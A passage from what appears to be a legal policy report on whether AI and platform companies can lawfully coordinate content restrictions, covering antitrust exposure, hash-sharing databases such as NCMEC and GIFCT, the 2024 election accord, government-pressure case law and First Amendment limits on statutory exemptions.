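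Even a final policy statement is the FTC's reading of the law and does not bind a court, so the agency would still have to prove deception in each case. An antitrust exemption would not protect a company from a deception charge, because deception is a separate offense that one company can commit alone. The companies with the election agreement could be fully protected from antitrust claims and still be charged with misleading their users.

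### Whether agreements on catastrophic risks would be safer

Officials have targeted joint work on climate, misinformation and bias, all of which divide the two American parties. An agreement against biological weapons would probably attract fewer hostile letters, because almost everyone shares its goal. But that depends on how real the danger seems. Many members of the climate alliances also believed they were preventing a catastrophe, and Ferguson called it scaremongering. Officials who doubt that an AI system could escape human control may react the same way to a pause meant to prevent that. Several of them were already hostile in September 2026, when the AI companies' leaders proposed slowing down together.

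The weapons agreement would be harder to defend in court than the climate pledges. Judge Kernodle refused to apply the per se rule to the three investment firms because they were investors putting pressure on another industry, an arrangement courts had little experience with. He wrote in the same opinion that competitors who agree to reduce output in their own industry automatically break the law. Two AI developers that agree to withhold their models are competitors acting within their own industry. The election agreement, which removes some answers but no products, would be more likely to be judged under the more lenient rule of reason.

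The AI companies' sincerity could also count against them. The judge in *Texas v. BlackRock* treated a shared moral motive as evidence that the investment firms had acted together. A judge who followed that opinion in the subscribers' suit over the alleged AI slowdown might treat the four leaders' common fear of disaster as a reason to suspect an agreement. The companies could respond that the opinion also distinguishes a promise to the public from a promise to each other, but the states overcame that obstacle with circumstantial evidence.

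Exchanging plans is risky too. The states separately claim that climate disclosures would let coal producers work out each other's future output. If AI companies tell each other which models have failed a safety test and how long the repairs will take, they reveal when competing products are likely to appear. A warning that describes only the dangerous capability would be safer than one that includes a release date.

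AI companies could reduce the risk further by applying Hanawalt and Fitch's distinction. They could agree on how much help with weapons a model may give and leave each developer to decide how to stay below that level. One might retrain its model, another filter the answers, and a third delay the release. Such an agreement limits a harmful by-product rather than the product itself, so it would be easier to defend without an exemption. But if no filter works well enough, developers could meet the standard only by withholding the model, and a plaintiff could argue, as the states did about coal, that the companies had agreed to cut output all along.

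## Shared databases of illegal content and the 2024 election accord

GARM's brand-safety rules led to a lawsuit against it and a congressional investigation. But social media companies have worked together against some other kinds of material since about 2010 with little antitrust trouble. They mostly use hash-sharing, exchanging digital fingerprints of known files so that other companies can detect copies without exchanging the files themselves. The closest real example of the election agreement is the accord on deceptive AI in elections that 20 technology companies signed in February 2024.

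### How hash-sharing works

Suppose a moderator finds a picture of child sexual abuse. Software calculates the file's hash, or fingerprint. Once someone has confirmed what the picture shows, the hash goes on a shared list with a label for the type of material. A second company calculates the hash of each picture its users upload and compares it with the list. If there is a match, the company decides how to respond. It might block the upload, close the account or ask a moderator to look. The second company never receives the original picture, which would be very hard to rebuild from the hash.

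There are two main kinds of hash. NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* explains that exact hashes, also called cryptographic hashes, show whether two files are identical. They almost never match the wrong file, but they miss copies of a picture that have been cropped or saved at lower quality.

Perceptual hashes describe roughly what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar hashes. Meta's perceptual hash, PDQ, turns a picture into 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures usually differ in about 128 of these digits, while a picture and a slightly altered copy may differ in only 10 or 20. A company using PDQ picks a cutoff, perhaps 31, and treats any smaller difference as a match. A higher cutoff catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. The most widely used perceptual hash is PhotoDNA. Thirty-seven members of the Tech Coalition,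 an industry group that fights online child abuse, reported using it in 2025.

Companies can compare hashes only if they calculate them the same way. Google and Meta used video formats that did not work with the main American database, so two nonprofits recalculated the hashes of more than 220,000 videos of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to the Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*. Even this simple cooperation therefore needs some agreement on technical standards.

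Hash-sharing finds only known files, so it cannot catch a picture that an image generator has just made. It also ignores context, so a clip from an execution video produces the same match in a recruiting post as in a news report. AI companies can still use it to check user uploads and training data. In 2025, Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million reports of possible abuse images in training data, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

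### Child sexual abuse material

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a private American nonprofit that receives reports of online child abuse and passes them to the police. Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. In 2012 the nonprofit Thorn led the creation of a platform for companies to share hashes, and NCMEC took it over in 2014.

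The abuse material is illegal, and a company that learns of an apparent case on its service must report it to NCMEC. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) does not require the company to search for cases, so it can decide whether to use hashes. A large service that knowingly fails to report can now face a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offense, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*.

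NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. The list saves much repeated work because abuse images can circulate for decades. Pictures of one child have appeared in reports to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

Congress has given this system legal protection much like an exemption. Except in cases of misconduct, federal law bars most civil claims and criminal charges over NCMEC's work as a clearinghouse (Lexaris, *18 USC 2258D*) and over companies' reporting and preservation of evidence (Lexaris, *18 USC 2258B*). Because an antitrust suit is a civil claim, these sections would probably block one over the reports or NCMEC's list. They would not clearly protect companies that exchanged hashes directly with each other.

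According to Counsel Stack, the law lets NCMEC share hashes with companies for the "sole and exclusive purpose" of helping them stop the online exploitation of children. This requirement is much easier to meet than the similar test in the Schiff–Banks bill, because a hash of an abuse image has almost no commercial use.

Even NCMEC lists some images that may not be illegal in themselves. Stella Polaris' *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform* describes a second list for "exploitative" images of identified victims, such as an ordinary photograph that abusers share along with abuse images. Few people would object to removing these images. But NCMEC keeps them separate, so a statute could protect the exchange of illegal images without covering both lists.

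### Sharing suspicions about accounts

Many offenders meet a child on one service, such as a game, and then move the conversation to another, so each company sees only part of it. The Tech Coalition's Lantern program, which began in August 2023, lets companies tell each other about suspicious accounts, web addresses and patterns of behavior, including repeated unwanted contact with minors.

These warnings often rest on one company's suspicion, so they are more likely to be wrong than a hash that analysts have checked three times. According to BSR, a consultancy that assessed the program's effects on human rights, participants are supposed to review each warning by hand and confirm that the account broke their own rules before acting on it. The same rule would suit warnings about distillation because it makes mistaken blacklisting less likely.

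Lantern had 31 participants in 2025, including three financial institutions, which can receive warnings but not send them. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* says that participants shared nearly a million warnings that year, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts and 27,646 web addresses. Both figures were far lower than in 2024, for which the *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* lists 102,082 accounts and 135,077 addresses. It is unclear why they fell, but a few unusually large batches in 2024 could explain it. The number of warnings is a poor measure of how much the program achieves.

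### Terrorist content and its growing definition

Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter announced a database of hashes of terrorist material in December 2016 and founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) the next year, according to GIFCT's *Fighting Terror with Tech*. The companies had been reluctant at first. One technology executive predicted that once governments heard of a central database of terrorism images, "they would all come knocking". European legislators changed the companies' minds by threatening regulation after the attacks in Paris and Brussels.

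The database originally covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, meaning al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. In 2019, after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, GIFCT added material made by attackers who film their violence. After a review in 2021, it added attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda. Its procedure for livestreamed attacks covers "mass violence" as well as terrorism, so GIFCT has since used it after shootings at a bank in Kentucky and a high school in Iowa.

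GIFCT had good reasons for each addition, and most people would probably have supported them. A UN list of jihadist groups, for example, did not cover the Christchurch gunman, a white supremacist. But in about five years, the definition went from two organizations on an official list to a set of criteria that a private body writes for itself.

At the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items, most of them images (GIFCT, 2025). GIFCT had 33 members by then. Seven more, including TikTok and Anthropic, joined in 2025 (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). Each member decides under its own rules what to do with a match (GIFCT, 2026), so adding a hash does not by itself remove anything from another member's service.

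### The "content cartels" criticism

The legal scholar Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, calls arrangements like this "content cartels", meaning arrangements between platforms to remove material or people "without adequate oversight". Douek does not accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law and thinks some cooperation does a lot of good. For example, Islamic State supporters had started using JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland. He could not moderate Arabic by himself, and one option was to remove all Arabic text. Joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic solution.

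Douek's main complaint is that nobody outside GIFCT can check its decisions. Outsiders could not see what was in its database or who had added it, and one company's mistake could spread to all the others. Members are free to ignore a match, but a small company without the staff to examine each one will probably remove whatever the database flags. The largest companies' definition of terrorism may therefore bind the smaller ones in practice.

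Reviewers make mistakes even when identifying child abuse images. In 2008 a British hotline, the Internet Watch Foundation, wrongly put a rock album's cover on its blocklist. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users could no longer edit Wikipedia. Terrorist content is harder to judge because the same video may be propaganda, journalism or evidence of a war crime. YouTube has deleted more than 100,000 videos from the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of abuses in Syria.

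GIFCT has changed a good deal since Douek wrote, and the changes address part of the criticism. It is now an independent nonprofit with an outside advisory committee, it publishes its criteria, and members can record that they disagree with a hash. It also asked terrorism researchers to examine the database and recommend improvements, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. But in 2024 its board still consisted only of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, although Discord and Twitch have since gained seats. Members had given feedback on only about 2% of hashes. In explaining why members remove hashes, GIFCT mentions their own reviews and comments from other members, but not appeals by people whose posts were removed.

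Douek thinks companies should cooperate on material that is illegal and fairly easy to define, but should each make and defend their own rules on lawful, disputed material, such as "glorification of terrorism". But most of GIFCT's database is material of this second kind. GIFCT labels most of its hashes by type, and about 76% of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. These roughly 1.6 million hashes make up more than two-thirds of the database. Only about 2% of the labels are for imminent and credible threats.

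### Why neither system has faced an antitrust case

Neither NCMEC's hash list nor GIFCT's database appears to have faced a federal antitrust suit. The closest case began in February 2022, when three adult performers sued Meta and the companies behind OnlyFans, a subscription site for adult material. Law Street Media's *Adult Entertainers Prevail in Biz Conspiracy Case Against Meta Platforms* reports that they alleged OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to put performers who used rival sites on a list of "dangerous individuals or organizations", and that Meta had spread the listing to other platforms through GIFCT's database.

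Judge William Alsup let the case proceed, Poritz reported in *Meta Fails to Shake Performers’ OnlyFans ‘Bribery’ Lawsuit* (2022). In September 2024 he ruled for Meta because the performers lacked evidence, though he criticized the company's "questionable recordkeeping", according to Mealey's *Judge Says ‘No Choice’ But To Grant Judgment To Meta* (2024). The performers had sued for interference with contracts and unfair competition, and *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans ‘Blacklisted’ Certain Adult Performers* does not list GIFCT as a defendant.

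The performers did not prove their claims, but they described a real weakness in the shared database. Members can learn almost nothing about a file from its hash, so they would have trouble noticing if one company labeled a competitor's advertisements as terrorism. Outside audits would therefore protect competition as well as speech.

Nobody has challenged the sharing of child abuse image hashes, probably because the images are illegal. Companies have no lawful business in them, so it is hard to see what legitimate competition their removal could harm. Illegality is a much weaker explanation for the lack of challenges to GIFCT, because many posts glorifying terrorism are lawful in the United States. A closed definition doesn't explain the lack of challenges either, since GIFCT has expanded its definition twice.

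A better explanation is that each company makes its own decision, because an antitrust plaintiff usually has to prove an agreement on conduct. GIFCT's members agree to pool information, and each can ignore it. But GARM also called its rules voluntary, and X sued anyway. The difference may be mostly in who loses money. X claimed to have lost a great deal of advertising and could afford to sue. If YouTube removes someone's video of an execution, that person has usually lost no business or property and so cannot recover antitrust damages. The adult performers fit this pattern because they sued over lost income.

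The absence of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that a judge would approve of GIFCT, but better evidence that hash-sharing can go on for years without an antitrust exemption. In Europe, privacy law has been the more serious obstacle. A temporary rule that let platforms voluntarily look for child abuse material expired on 3 April 2026, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. When the restriction that this rule lifted first applied, in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58%, which an antitrust exemption would not have prevented.

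### The Munich accord on deceptive AI in elections

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, TikTok and X. Several more companies joined later. Midjourney, a popular image generator, was not among the first signatories.

The accord covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other important figures in an election. It also covers such material when it gives voters false information about when, where or how they can vote. It does not cover text, such as a chatbot's written answer about election fraud. The signatories also promised to pay attention to context and to protect satire, art and political expression.

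They made eight commitments, which ran through 2024:

- develop tools such as watermarks that show where a picture came from
- assess their models for the risk of deceptive election content
- try to detect such content on their services
- respond to it appropriately
- share what they learn with other companies
- tell the public about their policies
- work with outside experts and civil society groups
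- support public education

Each commitment in the 2024 election accord applied only where it was relevant to a company's services. No company promised to refuse a particular request or take down a particular kind of picture, and the accord had no penalty for a company that did little.

That makes it much looser than the election accord. The difference shows in how X, which signed the accord in February 2024, sued over GARM that August. The accord left X in charge of its own rules, whereas X accused GARM of punishing it for changing them. X may also have simply objected more to losing money than to common standards.

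The accord's looseness also made it hard to enforce or even assess. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the signatories for details in May 2024 and later complained that their answers lacked specifics. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that works on voting rights, reviewed the companies' progress in early 2025 and criticized the lack of accountability. The companies mostly reported on themselves and used no common measures that would have let outsiders compare them.

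Some signatories clearly acted. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had turned down more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates and President Biden in the month before the election. But OpenAI already had a policy against making pictures of real people, so the figure is weak evidence that the accord changed anything.

The commitments expired well before the November 2026 midterm elections, and it is unclear whether the signatories agreed on anything to replace them. No one appears to have brought an antitrust suit over the accord, but nobody had much reason to sue over promises to build watermarks and educate voters. The lack of a suit, like GIFCT's record, therefore does not settle whether a stricter version would be lawful.

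### What a statute could protect

| Arrangement | Material | Who defines it | What companies share | Who decides what to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC's main list | Illegal | Congress | Hashes of checked files | Each company, but it must report |
| Lantern | Suspected child exploitation | The program | Warnings about accounts and addresses | Each company |
| GIFCT | Partly lawful | GIFCT | Hashes | Each company |
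| Election accord | Largely lawful | The signatories | Tools and lessons | Each company |
| GARM | Largely lawful | GARM and its members | A common standard | Disputed |

Congress could not separate these arrangements from GARM just by requiring each company to make its own decisions, because GARM claimed to meet that test. Protecting only the exchange of hashes and similar identifiers would not be enough either, because a new coalition of advertisers could circulate the web addresses of sites it accused of misinformation, and each address would be an identifier.

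The two requirements work much better if the exemption also covers only illegal material. NCMEC's main list would then pass easily, but a list of misinformation sites would not. Hashes of illegal sexual deepfakes would also pass if the statute let a company share a hash when it reasonably believed the picture was illegal, without waiting for a conviction. The definition should refer to particular criminal laws, so that only a legislature could widen it. GIFCT's members could add manifestos by revising their own criteria, but members of an exempt group would lose their protection if they added lawful material that way.

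This would leave most of GIFCT's database outside the exemption. That is probably a small drawback, since GIFCT has operated without an exemption since 2017 and could continue to do so. Congress could reduce the drawback further with a savings clause. Protecting "terrorist content" by name instead would raise the question of who decides what glorifies terrorism. A Stanford report that Douek cites went further and proposed antitrust safe harbors for companies that share information about disinformation and jointly ban forbidden content. Those safe harbors could easily have protected something like GARM.

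A statute could protect one part of the election accord, in which companies tell each other whether an AI system made a particular file, without requiring anyone to judge political speech. They could do this by sharing the software that reads their watermarks, for example. Whether AI made a video is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the video is satire or a malicious fake. A social media company that learned a video came from Google's generator could label it, remove it or leave it alone. Congress could protect this exchange whatever the video was about, as long as the companies did not agree on how to respond and did not identify the person who made it.

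Illegal files and facts about a file's origin are both narrow enough categories for a judge to check. Exchanging them involves little more than sharing information, so the exemption would mainly add legal certainty. Companies that signed the 2024 election accord could use it to exchange tools for reading watermarks, but their promise to refuse to produce the same lawful pictures and answers would remain unprotected. To protect that promise, the government would have to approve or supervise the content rule, and working that closely with officials could make the companies state actors, bound by the First Amendment.

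## Constitutional limits on government-supervised coordination

Close government supervision can shield companies from antitrust liability but expose them to constitutional claims. Lawyers call both doctrines "state action", so they are easy to confuse.

### Two doctrines with the same name

In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a raisin producer sued over a California program that withheld part of the crop from the market to keep the price up. Growers who did this on their own would have been running an illegal cartel. The Supreme Court allowed the program because Congress had not intended the Sherman Act to stop a state from regulating its own economy.

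Private companies can share a state's immunity from antitrust law if the state has clearly adopted a policy of limiting competition and its officials actively supervise what the companies do. In *FTC v. Ticor Title* (1992), title insurers jointly set fees that took effect unless state officials objected. The Supreme Court held that a power to object does not count as supervision if officials don't really use it.

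*Parker* immunity would be of little use to the AI companies because it comes from states, and California's approval would be a weak basis for an agreement that affects customers in all fifty states. Federal officials cannot grant it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise gasoline prices, and the Court answered that officials' tacit approval gave no immunity. Only Congress can exempt a national agreement, and it can do so with or without requiring government supervision.

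The First Amendment restrains the government, so a private company can normally refuse to discuss elections for any reason. But under *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Constitution applies to a company's decision when officials coerce the company or encourage it so strongly that the choice is really the government's.

Government approval alone usually does not turn a private decision into government action. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), Pennsylvania regulators had accepted an electric company's terms of service, which let it cut off customers who didn't pay. The Court treated the cutoffs as private decisions because the regulators had not ordered them. An official's signature on the election agreement therefore would not automatically make OpenAI part of the government for constitutional purposes. That risk grows if the official rewrites the agreement or presses companies to join,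 but the same involvement would strengthen a *Parker* defense.

### When pressure becomes coercion

Someone whose speech a company suppresses can also sue the official who pressured the company. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, points out that courts in such a case examine the government's conduct rather than the company's. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company became a state actor.

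The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) traces this rule to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A state commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered bad for young people. The commission mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited to see what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but the Court ruled for the books' publishers because the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats.

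In *Vullo*, the National Rifle Association accused New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, of making a similar threat in 2018. Vullo allegedly told Lloyd's executives that her department would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. It added that an inducement can also be coercive, quoting the federal government's view that "comply and I'll look the other way" is no different from a threat to prosecute.

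The NRA still could not collect damages from Vullo. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In July 2025 the appeals court granted Vullo that immunity because the link between valid enforcement against the insurers and harm to the NRA's speech was too indirect (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time in February 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*).

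*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made it harder to challenge government pressure on platforms in court. Two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. According to Justia's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), an appeals court had held that officials turned the platforms' decisions into state action by coercing or significantly encouraging them. The Supreme Court (2024) reversed without deciding that question, because the plaintiffs had not shown that a particular official pressured a particular platform about a particular topic before it suppressed their posts on that topic. Some platforms had begun removing such posts before the officials got involved.

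The Trump administration settled *Missouri v. Biden* on 23 March 2026. The court order bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening to punish social media companies unless they suppress protected speech. *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, from the Louisiana Attorney General's office, reports that the agencies also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" moderation decisions. *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, from the Free Speech Center at MTSU, explains that they may still give companies information that the companies are "free to use as they wish". Although the order covers only five social media services and a settlement does not bind other courts, the order sensibly distinguishes between giving a company information and controlling what it does.

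Judges ruled against federal officials in several other disputes over government pressure in 2026. In April, a court found that Attorney General Pam Bondi's demands, which led Meta and Apple to remove groups and apps, violated the First Amendment, Techdirt reported. In November, a judge halted an early review of ABC's broadcast licenses because it risked punishing protected speech, according to Common Dreams' *Free Speech Advocates Say Ruling Against FCC Carries Lesson for Media Outlets* (2026).

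In one of these cases, the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The judge in *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026) held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The government was expected to appeal, and Anthropic was fighting a second designation in another court, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Officials in these disputes used licensing and purchasing powers that Congress had granted for other reasons, and a power to approve or reject AI companies' agreements could be used the same way.

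### What *Moody* protects

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not interfere just to produce the balance of opinion it prefers.

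Corbin Barthold's *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that *Moody* also protects AI companies' choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. If that is right, Congress could not easily dictate what every chatbot tells voters, and developers would have an argument against a broad version of the FTC's proposed statement on steered answers. The comparison with platforms is imperfect because a platform arranges posts that people wrote, while a chatbot produces new text. In her *Moody* concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the judgment to an AI tool.

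Even a generous reading of *Moody* would not protect the election agreement from antitrust law. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), a news cooperative argued that the First Amendment protected rules letting its members keep competitors out. The Court replied that the freedom to publish does not include a freedom to combine to stop others from publishing. OpenAI may well have a constitutional right to decline certain election questions, but that does not give it a right to agree with Google that both companies will decline them.

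### How courts have treated AI outputs

No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's answers are speech. The question arose in a case about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's messages. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the company raise that right on their behalf but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the messages were speech. The case settled in January 2026.

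A Georgia judge took a different approach in *Walters v. OpenAI*, after ChatGPT falsely described a radio host as an embezzler. The judge ruled for OpenAI using ordinary defamation law, including the First Amendment rule that a public figure must prove the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Christian Dobson Santiago notes in *The Listener's First Amendment* that this treats ChatGPT's answer much like a publisher's speech, although the judge did not rule on whether AI output should be treated that way in general.

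In July 2026, a judge ordered Google to defend a suit over false statements its AI made about the conservative activist Robby Starbuck (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense against a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

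A suit by Elon Musk's xAI could have answered the question in a case about regulation. The company argued that Colorado's law on AI discrimination makes developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). But in April a magistrate judge granted both sides' request to pause enforcement while the state reconsidered its rules, HR Dive (2026) reported.

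Dobson Santiago argues that judges should ask what a chatbot's human audience has a right to receive, rather than whether the machine is a speaker. The best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans file a request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The foreign governments that sent it may have had no First Amendment rights, but the people it was addressed to did. On this theory, a voter could challenge official limits on a chatbot's answers even if neither the chatbot nor its developer had any rights. This approach seems more durable, but it could go too far. If courts treated every rule about a chatbot's design as a rule about speech, the families suing over their children's deaths would have a much harder case.

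### Boycotts as political speech

Companies with an election agreement might also claim that the agreement is political expression. In 1966, Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, stopped buying from white merchants after local leaders rejected their demands for racial equality. The merchants sued, and a state court ordered the boycotters to pay about $1.25 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott, so the merchants could recover only losses caused by violence.

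The Court reached the opposite result in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), where Washington lawyers refused to take cases defending the poor until their fees were raised. The lawyers argued that they too were making a political statement, since better pay would give defendants better lawyers. The Court assumed that better pay would have this effect but held the boycott illegal per se, because the lawyers were competitors seeking more money for themselves.

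AI companies would fall between the two groups. They would not be asking for higher prices, but they are competitors agreeing on what to sell, and each would benefit if fewer embarrassing answers made the news and no rival was willing to give those answers. A judge would probably find them closer to the lawyers. Even a purely political motive might not protect them. In another 1982 case, dockworkers refused to unload Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, and the Court held that the First Amendment did not shield their boycott from labor law.

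The same reasoning applies to the weapons agreement, so neither pair of companies could rely on the Constitution as a defense. The companies in either pair could, however, lobby together for a law that imposed the same rule on everyone, because joint petitions to the government are generally immune from antitrust claims.

### *Media Matters v. FTC*

Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, reported in November 2023 that major brands' advertisements were appearing next to pro-Nazi posts on X. Several advertisers paused their spending. In May 2025 the FTC, under Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation into whether the group had colluded with those advertisers. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the FTC demanded the group's budgets, its studies of digital advertising and the data behind them, and all its communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation.

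Media Matters sued in June. On 15 August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand, finding that the group would probably prove the agency had issued it in retaliation for the group's speech, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. In October, an appeals panel voted two to one against suspending the order. The majority noted that the FTC had not told Media Matters which law the group might have broken.

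On 16 April 2026, the day after it filed its settlement with three advertising agencies, the FTC withdrew the demand and told the court that the settlement had resolved the matter. Media Matters dropped its suit on 4 May. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), the FTC confirmed that the group was not a target and agreed never to send it a "substantially similar" demand. Because the case ended, the appeals court never ruled on whether the judge was right, and her decision is useful but limited precedent.

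The FTC also withdrew demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which rate the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard continued to litigate, and in October 2026 appeals judges asked its lawyer what harm the investigation and an advertising merger settlement had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

An antitrust exemption would have done little for Media Matters, which criticized X but did not belong to an advertising coalition. But the dispute shows that an antitrust agency can pressure speech without winning, or even filing, an antitrust case. If the same agency had to approve content agreements, it could favor companies that avoided groups its chairman disliked.

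### A weapons exemption and a misinformation exemption

Suppose Congress considers two statutes. The first exempts agreements to withhold information that would substantially help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The second exempts agreements to withhold "misinformation" if a federal official approves each one.

A law is content-based if it singles out speech because of its subject or message. Courts normally uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Viewpoint discrimination, which favors one side of an argument, is almost always unconstitutional.

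If chatbot answers are speech, the weapons statute is probably content-based, because whether it applies depends on what an answer is about. It is viewpoint-neutral, because it treats instructions for making nerve gas the same way whether the person asking is a terrorist or a pacifist. Weapons information does not automatically lose First Amendment protection, but the government's interest in preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as any. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes.

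The main danger for the weapons statute is loose drafting. "Weapons information" could include a history of the Manhattan Project or a chemistry textbook. A definition based on how much practical help an answer gives would be easier to defend. The Cato Institute similarly wants Congress to keep proposed federal AI standards from suppressing content beyond a short list of catastrophic harms.

The misinformation statute is harder to defend. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, holding that false statements do not lose First Amendment protection just because they are false. Fraud and defamation are exceptions, but most false claims about elections are neither. An official would also have to decide which claims were false enough to fall under the statute, so it might not be neutral in practice, even though people on every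 side say false things.

Suppose one group of companies wants its chatbots to stop claiming that mail ballots are widely forged, and another wants its chatbots to stop claiming that identification rules keep millions of citizens from voting. If an official approved only the first agreement, a judge would have no good way under the statute to tell whether the official was following the evidence or helping a political party. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that give one official this much discretion over speech, because favoritism is hard to prove afterwards.

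A narrower version might survive. The Supreme Court has indicated that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote, so Congress could exempt agreements about false polling dates and places. Officials can check such claims against a calendar and a list of polling places. This exemption would cover only a small part of the election agreement.

### Who could challenge them

| Challenger | Harm | Main difficulty |
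|---|---|---|
| User whose question a chatbot refuses | Loses an answer | Proving that the exemption caused the refusal |
| Campaign or publisher whose claims chatbots stop repeating | Loses an audience | The same |
| Company whose agreement the official rejects | Rivals get protection that it doesn't | A court might cancel the exemption for everyone |
| Subscriber or app maker with an antitrust claim | Loses money or choice | Proving the antitrust violation as well |

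Many users' claims would fail under *Murthy*, because AI companies already refuse some of these questions on their own. A user would have a stronger case if a chatbot stopped answering soon after an official approved an agreement. The approval would identify the official, the companies and the topic, which is most of what the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not show. The most sympathetic challenger to the weapons statute would be someone like a vaccine researcher whose legitimate questions every leading chatbot had begun to refuse.

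An antitrust plaintiff could avoid much of this difficulty. A subscriber would sue the companies over the agreement, wait for them to raise the exemption as a defense, then argue that the exemption is unconstitutional. Companies that relied on the misinformation statute could owe triple damages years later for an agreement a federal official had approved.

### Notice compared with approval

Under the Schiff–Banks bill, companies need only notify the Justice Department of a joint delay. For a content agreement, a similar rule would be much safer constitutionally than requiring government approval. An official who receives a notice does not choose which claims companies may suppress together, and under *Jackson* and *Blum* each company's decision is not attributed to the government.

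Notice does not remove the risk, because the official who reads it can still pressure companies informally. In the mid-1970s, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission urged the television networks to reduce sex and violence in the early evening, and they adopted a "family viewing" policy. The chairman had no formal power to approve the policy. A federal judge ruled in 1976 that the pressure had violated the First Amendment, though an appeals court later set the decision aside on procedural grounds. An antitrust official who told AI companies that a longer list of forbidden claims would "avoid questions" could cause the same problem.

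The Cato Institute similarly argues that voluntary federal standards can become mandatory in practice if the government buys only from companies that follow them. It suggests making officials disclose their communications with AI companies, and Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden have introduced the JAWBONE Act to address such government pressure. Publishing notices about content would serve the same purpose as those disclosures, but notices about weapons would need more secrecy because they might describe the flaw that the companies are trying to fix.

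### Whether lifting a burden can violate the First Amendment

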